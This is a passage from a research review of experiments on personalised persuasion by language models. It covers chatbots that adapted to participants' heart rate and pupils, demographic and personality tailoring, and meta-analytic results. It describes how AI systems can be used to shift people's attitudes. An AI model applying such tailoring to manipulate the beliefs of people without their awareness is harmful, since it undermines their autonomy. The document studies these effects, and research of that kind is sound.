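| Rated persuasiveness, after people knew | +0.33 points, not significant |
| Attitude movement towards the chatbot (1 to 7), all conversations | +0.57 points |
| Conversations in which the person moved towards the chatbot | 25 of 47, compared with 12 of 46 |

Persuasiveness ratings dropped after the disclosure, but there was no detectable drop in how far participants' attitudes moved. One participant said the chatbot hadn't changed their mind, but added, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid." People may judge a chatbot more harshly once they know how it works and still be influenced by it. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have lowered the ratings. With 24 people, the study could also have missed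 a drop in attitude movement.

It is also unclear whether the signals themselves helped. The comparison chatbot received neither the measurements nor the instructions to adapt. The adaptive chatbot asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which may have been more persuasive for everyone. A yoked control would keep the instructions the same but give the model a recording of someone else's heart rate and pupils.

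### Why the results differ

| Study | Tailored compared with generic | Matched compared with mismatched | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Better for Rome, unclear for trainers | Not tested | Ratings, hypothetical prices |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT experiment | Not tested | Very slightly better | Ratings |
| Xu and colleagues | Not tested | Usually better with fixed content | Comparative ratings |
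| Hackenburg and Margetts | No better | No significant difference | Attitudes |
| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | No better | Not tested | Attitudes, support for candidates |
| Salvi and colleagues | Inconclusive | Not tested | Attitudes |
| Eder and colleagues | Not tested | No better | Ratings, attitudes |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | Better, but the instructions also differed | Not tested | Ratings, attitudes |

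The results disagree partly because the studies used different comparison texts. Most of the clear gains come from comparing matched text with text written for the opposite kind of person, and matched text can do better there just because the other text is a bad fit. Gains over generic text are rarer, and the quality of the generic text varied. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as a persuasion expert and choose the strongest arguments, whereas Matz and colleagues used a one-line request.

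Results also depend on which outcome is measured, and the best evidence for this comes from experiments that measured more than one. In the preregistered experiment by Matz and colleagues, matching improved ratings but not prices. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, agreement had opposite effects on ratings and opinions. Comparing separate studies is less reliable because they also differ in other ways. Those that measured attitudes directly were mostly about politics and mostly used demographic information, while those that relied on ratings mostly used personality and often advertised products. Any of these differences could explain why their results differ.

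Better models may tailor more effectively. ChatGPT's advertisements produced a larger matching effect than GPT-3's, and an automated check found a much clearer difference between its high- and low-openness versions. But Simchon and colleagues gave ChatGPT an extra instruction to make each version slightly more persuasive to its audience. Tailoring in conversation does not reliably work either, since the debates were inconclusive and the larger *Science* study found only a small effect.

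Pooling the studies can't yet separate these explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of models with human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness. Only one comparison, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personalisation. The review included only comparisons with a human persuader, which excluded experiments that compared only tailored and generic model text.

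The 12 comparisons also contain little evidence about behaviour. One measured an intention, and another measured whether people followed advice in a quiz. Hölbling and colleagues classified the outcomes of the other ten as attitudes, but two of those were ratings of how effective a message seemed.

### Two readings of the evidence

One interpretation is that tailoring adds little to good generic text because people mostly respond to the same things. On this view, a strong argument for a policy persuades young and old alike, so a model can write one without knowing who will read it. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages moved different groups by similar amounts. Their own experiment had thousands of participants, measured opinions directly and included both generic and mismatched text. Its results were consistent with at most a very small average benefit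 from tailoring. Several later experiments also found little or no gain over generic text, including one that tried three methods of personalising.

The other reading is that these experiments tested poor tailoring. Teeny and Matz argued in a published letter that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits, and that GPT-4 had barely personalised its messages. The data support the second point. People who read a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic message to say that it would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that the evidence of personalisation was marginal and expect other methods to find an advantage. But they defend using demographics, arguing that these shape political attitudes and are what campaigns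 actually have.

Crude prompts may have weakened the effects in the personality studies too. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait in turn, so they used a single trait instead. The studies also used early models. People's beliefs may be more promising than their traits as a basis for personalisation. Noels and colleagues describe conversations in which GPT-4 addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs and reduced them by about a fifth, with effects that lasted at least two months. This result shows that such conversations can work, but not how much of the effect came from personalising them.

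Noels and colleagues also argue on logical grounds that the best possible tailored text is at least as good as the best generic text, because a model given information about the reader can always ignore it. They conclude that researchers should ask which method of personalising works best and by how much. The argument is sound, but it concerns the best text a model could write, and models often use personal information when ignoring it would produce better text.

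The second reading is also hard to refute, because anyone can blame a disappointing result on the prompt. Supporting it would require showing that some method of tailoring beats generic text written with equal care. Xu and colleagues improved their prompts by listing the features each message had to mention, but the same list would probably improve a generic message too.
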